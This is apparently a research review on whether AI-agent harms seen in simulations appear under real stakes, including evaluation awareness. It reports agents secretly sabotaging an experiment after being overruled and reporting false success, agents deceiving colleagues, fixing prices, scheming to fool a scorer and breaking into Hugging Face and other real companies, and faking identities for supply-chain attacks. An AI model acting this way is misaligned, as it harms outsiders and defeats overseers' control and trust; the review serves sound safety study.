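Lynch and colleagues found a case that is consistent with an effect in either direction. In their scenario, an agent on a fictional research project has objected to an experiment that would alter a model's ability to report on itself. After the project leader overruled the objections, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros and reported that everything had gone well.

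Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often suspected a test, as we would expect if it was acting out a story about a rebellious AI. But it sabotaged the experiment only slightly more often in runs where it voiced suspicion (7 of 12) than in runs where it didn't (4 of 8). Twenty runs are too few to tell whether suspicion made sabotage more likely, and the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

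The evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test is stronger than the evidence that they play villains when a setting seems fictional. The first includes experiments that changed the prompt or the model's internal state, while the second is mostly indirect. Researchers could test both effects by telling some agents that they are in a safety evaluation, others that they are characters in a novel, and others nothing. If the "novel" agents did the most harm, researchers would have to treat shocking results from obviously fictional settings with much more caution.

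### The few measurements in groups

Almost all of this evidence comes from models working individually. The most direct measurement in groups comes from Taraz and colleagues, whose five agents, all running on the same model, act for employees of a simulated company and have to staff two tasks. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have privately said that they refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment, but one of them has to work with him. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons.

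Of the 135 agents running on open models that tried to keep Alice or Carol away from Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

In the same runs, 90 of the 350 agents (26%) wrote in their reasoning that the situation, people or data seemed constructed. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90. Among the agents acting for Alice and Carol, 83% of those that suspected a test misled their colleagues, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness of a simulation.

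Taraz and colleagues' conclusion that the data rule out a large effect seems too strong. Even if we treat the agents as independent, the figures are compatible with anything from about 6 percentage points less deception among suspicious agents to 23 points more. The real uncertainty is greater because agents in the same run influence each other. The data do suggest that suspicion didn't make these agents much more honest, although here too the agents sorted themselves into the two groups.

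The effect of suspicion probably depends on what the agent thinks the test is for, which may explain why this result differs from the blackmail study. One DeepSeek agent guessed in its reasoning that passing the test meant not revealing the reason about Bob. An agent that thinks this way may invent an excuse, while one that thinks the test is about honesty may not.

Suspicion that the world is constructed is also easy to overcount in a population of agents. A first pass through the agents' reasoning flagged 3,768 sentences as possible signs of it, but only 1,417 of them treated the world as constructed. Many of the others accurately described that world, for example by noting that a colleague's messages came from an AI agent.

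In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious, each between four GPT-5.2 agents. They told some groups that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating them, others that they were completely isolated, and others that they had an audience that wasn't evaluating them. Over a debate, vocabulary became about 24–25% more varied in the groups told that people were monitoring them, compared with 18% in those told they had only an audience. Agents with an audience wrote longer messages.

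The experiment shows that a statement about observers can change how a group talks, but it didn't measure harm. Agents in isolated groups also read in their prompts that researchers were "absolutely NOT" watching, which could make them more suspicious. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) similarly finds that an agent's public statements can differ from what it writes elsewhere when its prompt gives disagreement social consequences. This matters for collusion and conformity because agents with no real reputation still respond to imagined consequences for it.

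None of these group studies varied whether agents thought the setting was real and measured how much harm the group did. The office in *Trilemma* would be a good setting for this experiment. In some runs, researchers could tell all five agents that they are in a test; in others, they could tell only Alice's agent, or none. The runs with one informed agent would show whether its behaviour changes what the others do. Another set of runs should include a notice that asks agents to behave carefully but doesn't mention a test. Otherwise, any improvement might come from a reminder to behave well rather than from a belief that nothing is at stake.

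## Have harms seen in simulation appeared where the stakes were real?

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best check on simulated harm is to look for the same harm where people could lose money, data or time. Several pairs of cases now allow this comparison, but none isolates the effect of the stakes, because the models, instructions and available actions also differ between the simulated case and the real one.

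### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs gave a single agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. A formula determined how much customers bought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the one human tester, but some of its runs failed. In one, it lost track of a delivery, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

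Anthropic then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar breakdown. The agent claimed to be a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie, and it sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security when employees corrected it.

The shop lost money partly because employees talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The simulation in *Vending-Bench* couldn't have shown this kind of persuasion because it used a formula in place of customers.

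Andon Labs later released Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several competing agents share one simulated location and can email each other. The company reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals to fix prices. The agents' instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and the model seemed to know it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's shop had no competitor to form a cartel with. When Anthropic added a second agent to manage the shopkeeper, the manager was also too lenient, approving generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. That looks more like Smallville's excessive politeness than the Arena's cartel, but the shop ran on older models with different instructions, so we can't attribute the difference to real customers.

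In Project Deal (2026), Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell employees' belongings on their behalf. People whose agent ran on a stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker model generally didn't notice. This is a real but mild harm. A simulation without people for the agents to represent could have measured the prices, but not whether anyone noticed the difference. The market was poorly suited to studying price-fixing, because sellers of different second-hand goods have little basis for agreeing on a price.

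### Two simulated sellers and the German petrol stations

For price-fixing, the better comparison is between *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) and a study of petrol stations. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. Their prices settled above the competitive level, and were higher when the prompt stressed protecting profits than when it pointed out that lower prices increase sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion.

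Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for a similar effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only where all of them had apparently adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations that used it but had no local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just setting prices more skilfully.

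The result matches the simulation's main finding that competing pricing programs can raise prices without any agreement between people. But the German software wasn't a language model, so the study supports a general worry about automated pricing more than it supports any figure from the simulation. It can't show whether a phrase in a prompt would change real prices.

### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to work alone

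The clearest case of a population of language-model agents causing real harm began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

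The agents shared only a server from which they could install software. Some noticed traces of other agents there, and one left a request for help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed what followed with a researcher from Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

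According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Impossible tasks seem to have started it. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

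Agents with such a task looked for a way to pass anyway. They worked out the secret strings within hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents then worked on fooling this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face, a real company, mainly to search for clues about it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and METR points out that the agents could have passed just by submitting the strings.

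METR had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR had no time to check these labels closely, and it found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. About 5% of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an internal research model.

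The agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Very few refrained, and none alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting one.

The group did enforce some limits. An agent that had found a way to send email asked the board whether it should write to a researcher for access to a data set. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. This exchange took place during an operation in which the agents later broke into a company.

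### Had any simulation shown this before?

Some of what happened resembled behavior seen in simulations. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and this time others copied it until it became a convention, much as letters did in the naming game. Once the attack started, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined it, which could be expected of models that conform to a visible majority.

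Other behaviour was harder to foresee. In the standard version of the Energy Society, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any. Each ExploitGym agent also had its own task, but some ran experiments that could ruin their chance of passing so that others would learn something. Agents that METR calls recruiters pressured the hesitant ones.

The volunteers may have been generous because they had little to lose. Many had already seen their secret string in a forbidden way and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. OpenAI gives another likely cause. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to channels it had never approved.

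GovSim, CIVA and Emergence World could not have shown the whole pattern, because their agents could talk openly and had no impossible test to pass. The closest precedent came from OpenAI's own training runs. In May, agents that couldn't reach a file they needed began leaving notes for each other on the same kind of server. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses these missed signals. They came from similar agents on nearly the same equipment, which is much closer to the real case than any simulated town.

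It is less clear that the group itself caused the harm. In mid-May, an agent had already used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file, so collective misalignment doesn't fully explain what happened. METR believes that the agents together reached results that one long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. This is plausible given how much they shared, but nobody has published a comparison with agents that had the same tasks and budgets and no message board. The 700 attackers also all belonged to one connected population, so they count statistically as a single observation.

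The models were also running under test conditions, not in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that customers get. That is more reassuring for a single agent than for a large population. If 5% of agents would break in under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.05%, or ten agents out of 20,000, and each of the ten could post what it found for others to use.

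### Agents that took real companies for part of a test

The Hugging Face attackers knew they had gone beyond their task. Other agents have done damage because they thought nothing they touched was real. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

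Each agent had to find a secret string on a fictional company's network and was told in its prompt that the setting was a simulation with no internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests, so the stakes were real although they were believed to be close to zero.

Three models were involved, and they handled the evidence differently:

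- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, after the test's designers had given their fictional target a name that matched the company's web address. In all four it eventually recognised that the systems were real. In two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea that it was there. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.
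- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the system had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models did what the test asked while holding a false belief that was arguably reasonable. This is a fair account of much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model continued after correcting its belief. Anthropic also says that even a model convinced it was in a simulation shouldn't have gone as far as Mythos 5 did to publish its package.

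Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with improvement but warns that the comparison was not controlled. The warning deserves more weight than the trend, because each model faced a different scenario, and if one of the three had stopped by chance, it would have been the newest a third of the time.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often Claude attacks strangers' systems, because most runs may never have come across a real system. To estimate that rate, Anthropic would have to count the runs in which an agent could have mistaken a real system for a target, and then count how many of those led to an attack.

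In these cases, models had less reason to hold back from breaking into computers if they believed the exercise was a test. This also complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave better than it otherwise would when it suspects a test.

### The same kind of attack, live and simulated

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools for breaking into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

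One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. Here too, agents that researchers were testing separately had begun to act as a population.

AISI can't yet say when an agent understood that it was acting on the real world, and describes its evidence as mixed. The instructions also left room for confusion. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models, notes that the prompt listed which networks were in scope but didn't tell agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible to complete as intended, though AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs without these errors.

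In September, AISI reported that in fully simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than the company's earlier models. The details resemble the live case. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, says that in independent tests described by OpenAI, Astra created fake identities and sometimes went ahead without human approval after asking for it.

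Rates of misbehavior in the live runs can't be compared directly with those in the simulation. In the live runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in one of 35 (3%) and Mythos 5 in nine of 43 (21%). These rates count any unsanctioned action against outsiders, while AISI's September finding concerns only supply-chain attacks. In the live case, a human stood in the way and some of the prompts were faulty. Runs in which agents found what other agents had left behind also weren't independent. Even if they had been independent, one case in 35 is compatible with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 15%.

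AISI published the simulated results after the live incident, when it was already known what to look for. The match shows that a simulation can reproduce this harm without endangering anyone, which is useful for testing remedies, but it is weaker evidence that a simulation would have predicted the harm. To learn how the stakes affect behavior, AISI could vary only the simulation's clues about whether the software project and its maintainers are real.

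### How far should a simulated result change our expectations?

Suppose that 10% of planned deployments would cause a certain harm, such as price-fixing, and that researchers simulate each deployment first. The harm appears in simulation for 80% of the deployments that would really cause it, and also for 40% of those that wouldn't, perhaps because the simulated agents have unusually tempting options. These numbers are invented.

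Out of 1,000 deployments, 100 would cause the harm, and the simulation shows it for 80 of them. It also shows it for 360 of the 900 harmless ones. After a positive result, the probability of real harm is therefore

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{80}{80+360} \approx 18\%$$

The simulation shows no harm for the other 20 harmful deployments and 540 harmless ones, so the probability of harm after a negative result is $20/560$, or about 4%. This is almost two-thirds lower than the risk before the simulation, while a positive result nearly doubles that risk but still leaves harm unlikely.

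Evaluation awareness changes these figures, and how it changes them depends on which agents it affects.

| What suspicion of a test does | Harm shown where it would occur | Harm shown where it wouldn't | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Hides half of all the harm | 40% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Hides half of the harm, but only where it would really occur | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
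| Makes more harmless systems act like villains | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |

In the second row, a positive result is as informative as in the first, because it is still twice as likely for a harmful deployment as for a harmless one. A negative result is much less informative, because the simulation now misses 60 of the 100 harmful deployments instead of 20. The risk that remains after a negative result is twice what it was in the first row.

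The third row, the most troubling, would apply if the systems that would do harm in real use were also the most careful during tests. We would then learn nothing from the simulation, whatever its result. Repeating it wouldn't help if the agents recognised the test every time.

An agent can also mistake real stakes for simulated ones. If it takes a real company for part of an exercise, it will behave as it does in exercises, so a simulation that it recognizes as a simulation may predict its real behavior quite well.

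Nobody knows the real values of the 80% and the 40%, and they can't be estimated from the paired cases. The AISI and Anthropic cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong, and there is no matching list of simulated harms that never appeared in practice. To estimate them, researchers would have to record what a simulation shows before each deployment and then follow all the deployments, including the uneventful ones.

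A company with pricing agents in 200 local markets could test whether simulations predict real harm by simulating each market, recording the results, and checking a year later where margins had risen without another explanation. But if 10% of the markets had the problem, only 20 would be available for estimating how often the simulations had flagged a real problem, and an estimate of 80% would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.
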